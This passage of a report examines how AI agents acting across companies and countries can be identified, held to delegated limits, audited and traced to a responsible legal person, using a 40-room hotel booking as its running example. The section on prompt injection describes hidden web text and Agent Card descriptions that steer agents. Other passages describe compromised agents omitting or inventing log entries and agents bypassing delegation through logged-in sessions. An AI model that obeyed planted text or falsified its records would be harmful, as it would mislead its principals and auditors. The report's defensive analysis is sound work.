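Parts of such a system exist. OAuth lets a service exchange one token for another that records who is acting for whom. But Reece points out that an outside relying party cannot verify from the new token that every step narrowed the authority, and concludes that no widely deployed mechanism meets the whole need. IETF's *A2A Trust* (September 2026) defines a grant for use between organisations, but it too is only a draft.

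### Signed consent for payments

Payment companies are working on a similar problem because they need to know whether a customer agreed to a purchase. Andrew Shikiar runs the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, which replace passwords with cryptographic keys. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he argues that every purchase by an agent needs a verifiable identity, a defined limit and a person who can withdraw permission. The customer would approve the limit with a method as resistant to phishing as a passkey, and the merchant and bank could cryptographically check this signed approval, often called a mandate. Shikiar names Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as contributions to this work.

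A spending limit would not always catch an order for too many rooms. Suppose the firm needs 4 rooms for 3 nights at $150 per room per night, a total of $1,800, and signs a mandate for up to $2,000. Forty rooms would cost $18,000, so the payment company would refuse a payment for the full amount. But if the hotel takes only a 10% deposit, the payment for 40 rooms would be $1,800, so it would go through and the hotel would reserve all 40. The mandate therefore needs to limit the number of rooms as well as the money, and somebody has to check the order against it.

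Another option is to ask a person to approve each large purchase as it happens. Reece would tie the approval to the exact action, including the quantity, the hotel and the customer, and let it be used only once. A refused order should not use up the approval. Otherwise someone could keep sending slightly wrong orders and force the firm's manager to approve the same booking each time.

The signature on an approval shows which details the system committed to, but it doesn't prove that those details appeared on the manager's screen or that the manager read them. If the screen showed only "Hotel booking, Japan", the manager might approve 40 rooms without realising it.

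### The September 2026 payments effort

On 10 September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International, the Singapore-based payments company behind Alipay+, announced joint work on "Know Your Agent" checks. The name comes from the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out. According to Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026), the work has three parts:

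- linking each agent to a verified operator, cardholder or business across the different networks;
- agreeing on shared security and behaviour requirements that agents must meet;
- monitoring agents continuously, using information about their identity and transactions.

Visa, Mastercard and Ant International each already have their own protocol for agent payments. Visa's is the Trusted Agent Protocol. Ant's is the Agentic Mobile Protocol, which uses a trust rating to control how much an agent may do by itself, according to FX News Group's *Ant International introduces open-sourced Agentic Mobile Protocol*. The companies will explore common principles through BuildFin.ai, a platform convened by Singapore's central bank, according to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*.

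The first part would help the hotel most, because it would let the payment companies link the agent to someone they have verified. It is less clear who that would be. In the example, the cardholder could be the Brazilian firm while the operator is in Singapore, and a claim against one would not extend to the other. Each network will also keep its own checks and make its own decisions, so Mastercard could still reject an agent that Visa accepts. The announcement gave no technical specification or timetable, and the result would not cover agents that never make payments.

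### KYA-OS

KYA-OS, short for Know Your Agent Operating System, is a framework for identity and delegation that is not limited to payments. Despite its name, it is not an operating system. Vouched, an identity verification company, donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March 2026. The foundation changed its name from MCP-I in April because it is meant to work with protocols besides MCP.

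The framework uses decentralised identifiers, which lead to a holder's public keys without requiring one central registry. Credentials record who delegated what to the agent, with explicit limits, and any change to a credential is detectable. In principle, the firm could state its limit of 4 rooms in one, and the hotel could check it without having dealt with the firm before. Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) defines three levels of conformance:

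- Level 1 works with existing identifiers and tokens, so companies can adopt it immediately.
- Level 2 adds full checks of decentralised identifiers, delegation through credentials, and revocation.
- Level 3 adds management of an agent over its whole life, unalterable audit records, and support for KYA-OS on both sides.

A hotel would therefore need to ask which level an agent supports. Credential-based delegation and revocation start at Level 2, so a Level 1 agent might offer little more than the ordinary tokens already described. The foundation reports early demonstrations in which an agent bought something for a consumer and the seller could verify the agent, the buyer and the permission. These show that the parts can work together, but with a willing buyer and seller they don't test resistance to fraud. The foundation describes the current specification as a starting point for development.

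### Stolen keys and tokens

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that a request with a stolen token looks legitimate to the server that receives it. The hotel might notice an unfamiliar network address or a strange pattern of orders, but often the first sign will be a bill sent to the Singaporean operator for a booking that none of its agents made.

Access tokens that expire quickly limit the damage from theft. An agent on a long task may also have a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens, and a thief who steals it can keep access for longer. MCP requires authorisation servers to replace refresh tokens regularly for applications that cannot securely store a secret of their own. If the thief and the agent both try to use the same old refresh token, the reuse is a sign that someone copied it.

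Credentials tied to a private key are harder to steal because the key never has to leave the agent's computer. But an intruder who controls that computer can still use the key there, producing valid signatures from a network address that looks normal.

### Genuine agents misled by hostile text

An agent with the right key and valid permission can still do the wrong thing because of something it read. This is called prompt injection. Suppose a travel website contains hidden text telling agents that only the most expensive suites are available. The Singaporean operator's agent reads it and books 4 suites. The order passes every check because the firm allowed 4 rooms. The problem emerges when the firm complains, and the evidence is in the text the agent read, which the hotel has probably never seen.

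The text can also come through the protocol itself. Ghumare notes that an attacker can put instructions in the descriptions and examples on an Agent Card, which may then reach the other agent's model. Signing the card doesn't help if its owner is the attacker. Reece leaves prompt injection outside the requirements for delegation, because limits on authority only restrict what a misled agent can do. A price limit would have helped in the example of the suites.

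The harm may also fall on another customer. The Singaporean operator's agent might have permission to cancel any booking made through the operator, and hostile text might cause it to cancel a stranger's. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. Reece would require the hotel to check both that the agent may cancel bookings and that the customer it is acting for is entitled to cancel this booking. The hotel can do the second check only if it receives the customer's identity, or at least a reliable reference to it, unaltered.

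### Permissions that are too broad

Broad permissions are hard to spot because they cause no errors. The hotel's software receives a valid request and accepts it, as the customer database did in McGuinness's example of the 80,000 records. An operator may find the problem earlier by comparing the permissions its agents have with the ones they use.

Long tasks make it harder to avoid giving an agent more permissions than it needs. MCP advises applications to request only the permissions they need. When an application needs another one partway through a task, it should also request its earlier permissions again so that it does not lose them. An agent that starts by reading room prices and later gets permission to book, change and cancel may finish with all four permissions, although it needs only one at a time.

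Some agents can also bypass the delegation. If the Singaporean operator's agent uses a browser that is already logged in to the operator's hotel account, it can order 40 rooms through the website without presenting the firm's grant. Reece's requirements assume that the agent has no such alternative. For that to be true, the operator must keep its own passwords and logged-in sessions away from the agent, and the hotel must refuse ordinary logins from agents, which requires it to distinguish agents from people.

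### Revocation that arrives too late

When an operator withdraws a credential, relying parties may continue to accept it until they learn of the change. Web Bot Auth has no revocation mechanism. An operator whose key is stolen can remove it from its published list, but websites may still have a stored copy. The draft's example allows websites to keep the list for 24 hours, during which a thief could continue placing orders with the key. Comparing the operator's records with the website's would later show which orders the website accepted after the key was removed.

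The hotel could ask the issuer about every order instead. This would catch a withdrawn credential sooner, but it would slow down each booking, fail whenever the issuer was offline and reveal to the issuer where its agents were doing business. Reece prefers that relying parties store signed revocation information themselves and refuse requests when that information exceeds a maximum age. The hotel could set the maximum age according to the risk, accepting day-old information for one prepaid room but requiring information from the last five minutes for 40.

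### Identity lost between protocols

When a request moves from one protocol or company to another, software has to translate its fields, and some may have no equivalent on the other side. Security rules can also remove information about who a request is for. An MCP server must not pass the token it received to another service, because that service could be tricked into accepting a token meant for another recipient. The server has to use a separate token, which may identify only the server. According to tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), developers have asked for a standard way to show on whose behalf the server is acting, and companies have improvised in the meantime.

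Reece reports that two independent projects, EMILIA and OASNT, ran into a related problem. Both let a relying party verify that a human approved an exact action, but neither fully carries the rule requiring that approval along a chain of delegation. EMILIA's developer reports that the project's translation into existing token formats does not yet include the rule, while OASNT stores it in the relying party's own settings. Reece suspects that the formats cause the problem, since two different designs have the same gap. Reece also has an implementation that is said to meet every requirement, but has not yet published the details.

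Suppose the firm's grant allows 4 rooms but requires a manager's approval for any booking over $1,000. If the Canadian operator's software translates the grant into a format with no field for approval, the hotel receives what looks like a normal order. Reece proposes that relying parties refuse any approval requirement they do not recognise, but that does not help when the translation has dropped the requirement. If the hotel had also received the firm's original signed grant, its software could have found the requirement there. Before connecting two systems, operators can test for this fault by sending an order that needs approval and checking whether the requirement reaches the other end.

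## Keeping records that show which agent did what

The hotel runs its checks when the order arrives. If the hotel accepts an order for 40 rooms and the firm later says it wanted 4, somebody has to find out where the number changed. Four organisations in four countries each hold part of the evidence, and each keeps records for its own purposes.

### Why ordinary logs do not join up

An ordinary log is a file to which software adds a line when something happens. Suppose an investigator asks all four organisations for their logs three months after the booking. The task might appear as "trip 118" in the firm's log, "job 5520" in the Canadian operator's and "reservation 90417" in the hotel's, with nothing to show that these are the same booking. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain, because each organisation's records stay within that organisation. The investigator could try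 to match entries by date and price, but would be guessing if many bookings looked alike.

Times are hard to compare too. When it is 10 p.m. on 3 March in São Paulo, it is 10 a.m. on 4 March in Tokyo, so a log that omits the time zone can make an order appear half a day away from the instruction that prompted it. Clocks also drift. If an agent answers a message within a second but its computer's clock is five seconds slow, the reply appears to come before the message. Some logs may also no longer exist. The Singaporean operator might delete its logs after 30 days to limit the personal data it holds, while the hotel keeps its reservations for years for tax purposes.

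A log can be preserved and still omit the detail that matters. Nian, Yuan and colleagues show in *Auditable Agents* (2026) that if no relevant entry contains a field on which a rule depends, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule, however many events the log lists. If the Canadian operator's log records that its agent delegated a booking but not for how many rooms, the operator cannot use the log to clear the agent. Records of failed attempts also help to identify the cause of an error. If the hotel's system had seemed to time out and the agent had sent an order for 4 rooms ten times, the total would also be 40, but the cause would be a faulty retry instead of a misread number.

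The organisation that keeps a log can usually edit it. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, points out that commercial tools for monitoring an agent collect their data from the agent's software or its operator's systems. A compromised agent can therefore leave out or invent entries, and a dishonest operator can rewrite them before anyone else sees them.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the job of keeping records coherent across organisations to the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. This works when one company coordinates all the agents. But the hotel's order passed through two operators' systems with no shared orchestration layer, so the operators would need to agree on a record format.

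### The agent auditing architecture

Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT have drafted such an agreement at the IETF, which has not adopted it. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives an example much like the hotel's. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight, the agent contacts a booking agency's agent, and that agent contacts an airline's. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel, and cannot tell which of the three agents was at fault.

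Under the architecture, each participant records its own part of the task. There are four types of audit record:

- an interaction record contains what people and agents told each other, such as an instruction, an approval or a refusal;
- an action record describes something an agent did to an outside system, as observed at the point where it took effect;
- a delegation record states who passed authority to whom, with its scope and limits;
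- an authorisation transition record describes a change in what an agent may do, such as a new approval or an expired permission.

Every record also carries a shared audit context, which includes a trace identifier that stays the same for the whole task and a reference to the previous record. The context travels with each request in web headers or an access token, so no central body has to match the records afterwards.

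The records go to an audit store, which should be separate from the agent because an agent's own record of its actions is weak evidence to an outsider. The September version of the draft adds a simpler option in which each agent has its own store and sends its records to the agent it is dealing with over their existing connection. This option requires more trust in the operators but leaves copies in more than one place.

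Kühlewind and Birkholz designed the architecture for investigations after the event, so it would not have stopped the order for 40 rooms. It is also far from ready to use, because the field names in its examples are placeholders and the record formats, web headers and guidance on how long to keep records have not yet been written.

### Joining the records of the 40-room order

If all four organisations followed the architecture, they would hold at least these records, all with the same trace identifier.

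| Record | Holder | Type | Contents | Preceding record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brazilian firm | Interaction | Instruction to book 4 rooms | None |
| 2 | Canadian operator | Delegation | Authority for 4 rooms passed to the Singaporean operator's agent | 1 |
| 3 | Singaporean operator | Action | Order for 40 rooms sent to the hotel | 2 |
| 4 | Hotel | Action, as the hotel observed it | Order for 40 rooms received from the Singaporean operator's agent | 3 |

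An investigator would work backwards:

1. Record 4 gives the trace identifier and names the Singaporean operator's agent.
2. The investigator asks the Singaporean operator for its records with that identifier and receives record 3. Both records say 40, so the order did not change on its way to the hotel.
3. Record 3 refers to record 2, which the Canadian operator holds. It says 4.
4. Record 2 refers to record 1, which also says 4. The firm did not mistype the number.

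The number changed between records 2 and 3, but either agent could be at fault. The Singaporean operator's agent may have misread the message, or the Canadian operator's agent may have recorded 4 and sent 40. The message itself would resolve this if the Canadian operator's agent had signed it and the Singaporean operator had kept it. Without a signature, each operator could produce a different copy. The investigator also needs both operators to hand over their records, which may take a court order.

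### The chance that a chain survives

The order crossed from one organisation to another 3 times. Suppose each crossing leaves a joinable record with probability p, independently of the others. The whole chain then survives n crossings with probability pⁿ. If p is 0.9:

- with 3 crossings, the chain survives with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, or about 73% of the time;
- with 6 crossings, it survives with probability 0.9⁶ = 0.531, or about 53% of the time.

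For a chain of 6 crossings to stay intact 95% of the time, each crossing would need to leave a joinable record about 99.1% of the time.

Crossings are not independent if they share a cause of failure. If the records of all three crossings depended on one logging service that worked 90% of the time, the full chain would survive 90% of the time instead of 73%, but the chance of losing all three records would rise from 0.1% to 10%. At the other extreme, if the failures never coincided, the chain would survive only 70% of the time. Shared deletion schedules have a similar effect to a shared logging service because all the records of an old case may be deleted in the same month.

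Record losses are also not independent when someone has a reason to lose a record. The operator whose agent made the mistake benefits most from a missing record, so a survival rate measured on routine bookings will be too high for disputed ones. If the record at the faulty crossing survives only half the time, the chance that the hotel's whole chain survives falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 41%.

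The full chain of records is much more likely to survive if the organisations on both sides of each crossing keep a copy. If each copy survives with probability 0.9, at least one survives with probability 0.99. The full chain then survives 3 crossings 97% of the time and 6 crossings 94% of the time, again assuming independence. This is a good reason to exchange records at each hand-off. A partial chain is still useful because the shared trace identifier connects the records on either side of a gap. If record 2 were missing, the investigator would know that 4 became 40 somewhere between the firm and the hotel, but not which operator was responsible.

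### Attestation

Attestation is signed evidence of what software ran. In its stronger form, the computer running the agent produces evidence about its own state, a separate verifier compares that evidence with approved values, and the audit record includes the verifier's signed result. In its weakest form, the agent's software signs its own claim.

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested a form of attestation that checks an agent's model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions). They simulated a group of eight organisations and ran most attacks 75 times in each set-up, using five models, five wordings and three repetitions. Without any defence, the system stopped none of the attacks that secretly replaced the model and 27% of those that replaced the system prompt. With attestation, it stopped every attack of both kinds.

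These conditions were favourable because the checks ran in the same program as the agents, on a computer that no attacker controlled. In Nguyen and Husain's released software, the report comes from the computer that hosts the calling agent, so a dishonest host can send a false one. Attestation could show the hotel's investigator that the Singaporean operator's agent was running its approved model and instructions, but not why the model changed 4 to 40.

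### Transparency logs and receipts

A simple way to protect a log is to put in each entry a fingerprint of the entry before it. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to change every later fingerprint. Nguyen and Husain's system does this and also signs each entry, as does Aegis, a checkpoint for agents' tool calls that Nian, Yuan and colleagues describe. In a test of 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is very little compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model takes to respond. But both systems leave out information that matters to the hotel. Nguyen and Husain's log does not yet record who delegated to whom, and Aegis records which agent made the call but not the full chain behind it.

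An operator that holds the whole log and the signing key can still change an entry and rewrite everything after it. A transparency log, which is an append-only public record that outsiders can check, makes this much harder. According to *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), websites' security certificates already rely on such logs, which cover billions of certificates.

The log's operator can prove that it contains a record without sending out the whole log. For a log of eight records, the software computes a fingerprint of each record, then of each pair, then of each group of four, and finally of all eight. To prove that record 3 is included, it supplies three fingerprints, those of record 4, the pair 1–2 and the group 5–8. Anyone can combine these with record 3 and check that the result matches the final fingerprint. Doubling the number of records adds one fingerprint to the proof, so a log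 of about a million records needs 20. Independent witnesses can sign the final fingerprint, which makes it hard for the operator to show different histories to different people.

When somebody registers a record, the log returns a receipt that proves the record existed in that form at that time. Suppose the Singaporean operator responds to the hotel's complaint by writing a new record in which the Canadian operator's agent asked for 40 rooms. Even if the operator backdated the record, the receipt would show a registration date weeks after the booking. A receipt does not show that a record is true, though, so an operator that promptly registers a false record will still get a valid receipt.

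Figuera proposes that the service receiving a request should write the record, since it observes the request directly and usually has no reason to protect the agent. In this design, called Sello, the hotel would sign a receipt for the order, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish it in a transparency log. The access token contains the owner's encryption key. If that key belonged to the Brazilian firm, the firm could discover the problem the same day. The receipt contains a fingerprint of the order instead of its text, but the firm could compute the fingerprint of the order it expected, for 4 rooms, and see that it differs from the one in the receipt.

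Each Sello receipt takes up only 467 bytes and needs only about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time to make, measured on a laptop with a simulated log and no network delay. Missing receipts are a bigger problem. An agent that avoids participating services leaves none, and if a log holds twenty receipts but returns only ten, those ten will still pass every check. Figuera reports that no services had adopted Sello in 2026 and that they had no inherent incentive to do so. The hotel might be an exception, because a receipt would support its claim for payment.

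### Labels on content

Audit records trace actions to their source, and other tools do the same for content such as images, audio, video and text. Content credentials, a standard from the industry coalition C2PA, attach signed information to a file about which tool made it and any later edits. The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect. China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, require visible labels on some AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata that name the service provider.

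A label on an output does not identify the agent that acted. Suppose the order for 40 rooms came with an AI-generated guest list. The label might name the company whose model wrote the list, but that company could have millions of customers, and any person or agent with a copy of the file could have sent it. The order itself, a few numbers in a form, would probably have no label. Labels can also disappear when somebody takes a screenshot or copies the text into another document.

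Figuera describes a specification called Agent Receipts, which its creator presents as content credentials for agents' actions. The agent's platform signs a statement about each action, which connects the action to an agent. But the platform is vouching for its own agent, so the receipt is weaker evidence than one signed by the party the agent dealt with, such as a hotel.

### Tests of reconstructing a trace

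Agents' output often ends up in an email or report without the records of how it was produced. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden signals in the text could help identify which agent wrote it. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes its choice of words. An auditor with all the keys can work out which agent probably wrote each passage.

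The main test used transcripts of tasks that a group of agents had failed, annotated to show which agent was responsible and at which step. It applied three automated methods for identifying that agent, first to the complete transcript and then to damaged versions. The table gives the range of their success rates.

| Transcript | Without hidden signals | With hidden signals |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 35–54% | 33–54% |
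| Agents' names removed | 0–4% | 22–24% |
| Boundaries between messages scrambled | 25–34% | 35–37% |

Removing the names made the methods almost useless, and the hidden signals restored about half of their accuracy. But even with complete transcripts, the best method named the right agent only 54% of the time, and none found the exact step more than 26% of the time. Software may therefore still fail to find the cause of a complicated failure when the records are good. The hotel's investigator has an easier job, because they can find the hand-off by comparing one number across four records.

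Under cooperative conditions, the signals linked 82–87% of the text to the right agent in conversations among four to six agents. But every agent has to take part, heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the researchers did not test it against people trying to remove or forge it. A hotel order probably has too few words for the method to work. The method is better suited to long reports that several agents wrote together, and Nian, Yuan and colleagues do not consider it a substitute for good logs.

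### Accurate records of a wrong instruction

If the firm's manager had typed 40 by mistake, all four records would accurately show 40. The investigator could show that the agents had followed the instruction, but not what the manager had meant. In the example of the suites, the record of the booking would be correct but would not reveal the hidden text that led to it unless the operator also recorded what the agent read. The Singapore Consensus recommends that developers log the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

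Signatures do not remove this problem. Reid and colleagues note that an organisation that signs a record commits itself to the record's accuracy but does not prove that the action took place. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture cannot deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators that all collude.

### Privacy and cost

Detailed records can expose the aims of the people behind an agent. The firm's instruction, for instance, might name the company it hopes to take over. A trace identifier carries the same risk as any identifier that several services share, and the list of agents in a chain can reveal a firm's suppliers. Even a public log that contains only fingerprints shows that something happened at a particular time. Fingerprints also do little to hide the contents of short messages, because an outsider who knows the format can compute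 the fingerprint for every likely number of rooms and see which one matches.

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several precautions. An organisation can keep the text in its own store and register only a fingerprint, encrypt identifiers so that only a chosen auditor can read them, or use a different identifier with each service. It can also replace the earlier part of the chain with a random code before a request leaves its systems. The Canadian operator could do this to hide the firm's name from the hotel. The investigator would then depend on the operator to explain the code, and could trace the request no further if the operator had deleted the key.

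Storage is a minor cost for most operators. If each of the 1.8 million instances a year in McGuinness's example made ten requests, the Sello receipts would take up about 8.4 gigabytes (18 million × 467 bytes). Keeping 100 kilobytes of conversation for each instance would add 180 gigabytes, and it would all fit on an ordinary laptop. Protecting the records for years, removing personal data and answering investigators' requests would probably cost much more.

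Operators bear those costs, while much of the benefit goes to firms and hotels with a complaint. The Brazilian firm could require record-keeping in its contract with the Canadian operator and pay for it through a higher fee. The firm has no contract with the Singaporean operator, so the Canadian operator would have to pass the requirement on.

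## Finding the responsible person in another country

Good records can lead an investigator to the Singaporean operator's identifier, but the hotel can only bill a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation that can owe money and appear in court. No country treats an AI agent as a legal person.

### Linking an identifier to a legal person

An issuer creates a binding by checking who is applying for an identifier and recording the result. For an individual, it typically compares an identity document with the applicant's face. For a company, it needs to check that:

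- the company exists, according to an official register;
- the individual who applies may act for the company;
- the applicant controls the private key that the agent will use.

If the issuer skips the check on the individual's authority, a stranger could register an agent in the name of a real travel company.

Company registers are national and have no common numbering system. Japan's tax agency gives each company a 13-digit number, Brazil's tax authority gives each a 14-character one, and Canada has separate federal and provincial registers. The hotel's software would have to identify which register a number came from and use that register's search method.

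Even a genuine entry may lead to a company with no assets, or to a director who lends their name for a fee. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "straw principal" for an individual who stands in for the real culprit. It predicts a black market in verified identities, because every real-name registration scheme has produced one.

Many companies also don't identify their agents individually. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. When agents share a key, a binding can lead to the right company but not to the right agent.

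### The Legal Entity Identifier

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies an organisation worldwide. Regulators created it after struggling during the 2008 financial crisis to work out which companies were exposed to the failed bank Lehman Brothers. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit in Switzerland, oversees the system. Accredited issuers check each applicant against its national company register. More than 2.5 million organisations have an LEI, and anyone can look one up for free to find the holder's legal name, address and company number.

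GLEIF's own LEI is 506700GE1G29325QX363. The last two digits help catch typing errors. Software replaces each letter with a number, from 10 for A to 35 for Z, and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1. For this LEI, the result is 5,067,001,614,116,293,252,633,363, which leaves a remainder of 1. If somebody types 4 instead of 3 at the end, the remainder is 2 and the software rejects the code.

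This doesn't stop an impostor from copying a correct LEI, since the codes are public. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) addresses this with signed credentials. GLEIF authorises an issuer, the issuer verifies the company's representatives and gives the company a credential, and people within the company can then hold credentials for their roles. An agent could use a vLEI as follows:

1. A purchasing manager at the Singaporean operator signs a statement that lets the agent place orders.
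2. The agent sends this statement to the hotel with its order.
3. The hotel's software checks the manager's signature and role credential, then the company's credential, then GLEIF's authorisation of the issuer.
4. It looks up the LEI in the company's credential and finds the operator's legal name and address.

The final delegation, to software, needs rules beyond those for human roles. *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) reports that GLEIF is among the organisations working on this. A company must also renew its LEI every year, and the details may be out of date if it lets the LEI lapse. Someone who runs an agent on a laptop for private purposes cannot get an LEI.

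### Registering agents somewhat as companies are registered

Registering a company creates a new legal person and makes public who can act for it. Proposals for AI agents differ on whether registration should do both.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a register of advanced robots and, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most autonomous ones. The Commission never proposed such a status. One objection is that companies could use it to avoid paying for harm. If an agent booked 36 unwanted hotel rooms for 3 nights at $150 a night, the bill would be $16,200. If the agent were the only party liable and had $100 in its account, the hotel could recover at most $100 of that.

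*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes registering agents as legal objects, each linked to one or more identified legal persons. This is closer to registering a ship than founding a company, because the agent itself has no legal obligations. Each agent would come with machine-readable legal terms, and software would check its actions against them in real time. The registry would be independent of the company that deploys the agent.

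Blycha and colleagues want to close what they call the legal attribution gap: current protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly granted the authority. They argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. This would give operators a strong reason to register but would also shut out people in countries without a registry. They acknowledge that participants outside the framework are one of its limits.

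Either approach would suit operators and long-lived deployments better than short-lived instances.

### What WHOIS showed

WHOIS, the public record of who holds each domain name, is the closest precedent for a worldwide register of people responsible for things online. Until May 2018 anyone could look up a domain and usually see the holder's name, postal and email addresses, and telephone number. Police and trademark lawyers relied on it, but spammers and stalkers could use it too.

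In 2010 the research organisation NORC checked a sample of the records for ICANN and found only 23% fully accurate. ICANN's later tests, which ended in 2018, found that nearly all records had at least one working email address or telephone number. Both results can be true because a record with a working email address can still give a false name. Many holders also paid a privacy or proxy service to list its details in place of theirs.

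The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires a legal basis for publishing personal data and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Eight days earlier ICANN had adopted emergency rules that removed most personal details from the public record. Registrars could apply the rules to customers anywhere, and many did.

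The change also hid companies' details, although GDPR protects only people. A registrar cannot always tell whether a record names a company or an individual, and ICANN does not require it to find out. An agent registry could avoid this by asking applicants which they are and publishing only the names of companies.

### How requests for hidden data fare now

Since November 2023 people have been able to ask for hidden details through ICANN's Registration Data Request Service, which forwards each request to the registrar. Participation is voluntary for registrars. According to ICANN (2026), the two-year pilot had these results:

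| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Domain names looked up | More than 40,400 |
| Disclosure requests submitted | More than 3,700 |
| Approved | 26% |
| Denied | 55% |
| Partly approved, or data already public | 19% |
| Share of domains with participating registrars at the end | 46% |

Only about 960 requests in two years therefore led to full disclosure. The denial rate is hard to interpret because some requests were rightly denied. ICANN's *Registration Data Request Service Usage Metrics* (2024) counted 209 early cases in which the requester had to correct something before the registrar could proceed. Domain Incite's *Tucows quits ICANN's Whois disclosure pilot* reports that Tucows, a large registrar, left the pilot, complaining that the pilot's statistics made denials look artificially common.

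Data requests to Tucows fell from just over 2,000 in 2018 to just under 500 in 2025, according to Tucows' *Tiered Access Directory (TACO)*. The drop could mean that fewer people needed the data or that more had given up asking.

ICANN's *RDRS Standing Committee Findings Report* (2025) identifies several gaps in the service. It does not verify who is asking, so a registrar cannot easily tell a police officer from an impostor. Registrars do not have to reveal the customer behind a privacy or proxy service, and when they reply that the data is already public, the public record may show only the proxy's name. The service also does not cover country domains such as .sg and .jp, so if the Singaporean operator used a .sg domain, the hotel would have to ask elsewhere.

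Registrars normally have up to 30 days to respond, according to *Cops get special Whois access rights* (Murphy, 2026). In the pilot's first months, approvals took an average of 14 days. A new rule gives registrars 24 hours to answer urgent police requests, such as those involving a threat to life, and ICANN (2026) caps any extension at 72 hours from receipt. But the rule will not take effect until ICANN can authenticate police. Sinha (2026), writing for ICANN's board, said tests would begin in December 2026.

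Requesters can complain to ICANN, but most complaints have not led to an investigation. Of 77 complaints between September 2025 and March 2026, ICANN closed 47 as out of scope and investigated registrars over 26, according to its *gTLD Registration Data Disclosure Requirements Post‑Registration Data Policy* (2026).

In March 2026, ICANN's board declined to adopt a proposed permanent system and asked for more policy work, according to CADE's *ICANN approves governance updates and key operational decisions*. The current service will run until December 2027, according to Dreyfus' *How will ICANN's Registration Data Request Service reshape access* (2026). By then, the data will have been hidden from public view for more than nine years. The founders of an agent registry should therefore decide who can obtain hidden names, and how quickly, before they register anyone.

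### The hotel's request across four countries

Suppose the Singaporean operator ignores the hotel's complaint about the 40 rooms. The hotel knows the agent's domain name but not the company behind it. The table shows what each party can add to what the hotel knows. The times are assumptions and apply only if nobody appeals.

| Who holds the fact | What the hotel needs | How it can get it | Assumed time |
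|---|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar | The operator's legal name | A disclosure request | 30 days |
| Singapore's company register | The operator's address and directors | A public search | 1 day |
| Singaporean operator | The Canadian operator's name and message | Cooperation or a Singapore court order | 60 days |
| Canadian operator | The Brazilian firm's name and instruction | Cooperation or a Canadian court order | 60 days |
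| Brazilian firm | Who typed and approved the instruction | Cooperation or a Brazilian court order | 180 days |

Done one after another, these steps take 331 days. If the Singaporean operator deletes its logs after 30 days, the evidence could disappear before the registrar replies. The hotel should therefore write to the agent's published contact address at once and ask the operator to preserve its records.

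Courts in Singapore and Canada can order a party to name a wrongdoer, even if that party became involved innocently. Lawyers call this a Norwich Pharmacal order, after a 1973 English case. The hotel would have to persuade the judge that somebody had probably wronged it, which is harder when an agent may only have misread a number. Privacy laws in both countries allow disclosure under a court order. They are less of an obstacle when the hidden party is a company, although a contract may require the operator to keep its customers' names confidential.

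In Brazil, a court can order an online service to hand over access records for a civil case. But Brazilian law requires commercial services to keep those records for only six months, and the hotel would not reach this stage until day 151.

The hotel could ask a Japanese court to request the evidence from abroad. Japan and Canada are not parties to the 1970 Hague Evidence Convention, which streamlines such requests, so the request would normally go through diplomatic channels. Hiring a lawyer in Singapore and applying there directly would probably be faster. With $16,200 at stake, though, lawyers in three countries could easily cost more than the hotel recovers.

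The hotel may not need to search beyond Singapore. Under Japan's Commercial Code, a business that did not know it was dealing with somebody's representative can generally demand performance from the representative. If Japanese law governs the booking, the hotel could claim against the Singaporean operator, which could then pursue the Canadian operator under their own contract. The hotel would need only the first two facts in the table. A registry that published operators' legal names would shorten the search from 31 days to about one.

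A break-in would justify a police investigation, but a mistaken booking probably would not. Japan, Canada and Brazil belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which lets their police ask one another to preserve computer data urgently. Singapore had not joined as of 2025, so its police would have to rely on other arrangements.

### National rules and mutual recognition

None of the five jurisdictions below generally requires an agent to have an identifier that leads to a legal person. Otsuka and colleagues compared the jurisdictions' main instruments in April 2026, and China has since added to its own.

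| Jurisdiction | Main instruments | What they mean for agent identity |
|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act transparency rules from August 2026; digital identity wallets | People must learn that they are dealing with AI, but the wallets are mainly for citizens |
| US | Concept paper from the standards agency NIST; federal AI Agent Standards Initiative | No federal law on AI identity |
| China | Content-labelling rules; agent standards; guidelines on agents | Labels are compulsory for some content, but agent identity codes are still voluntary |
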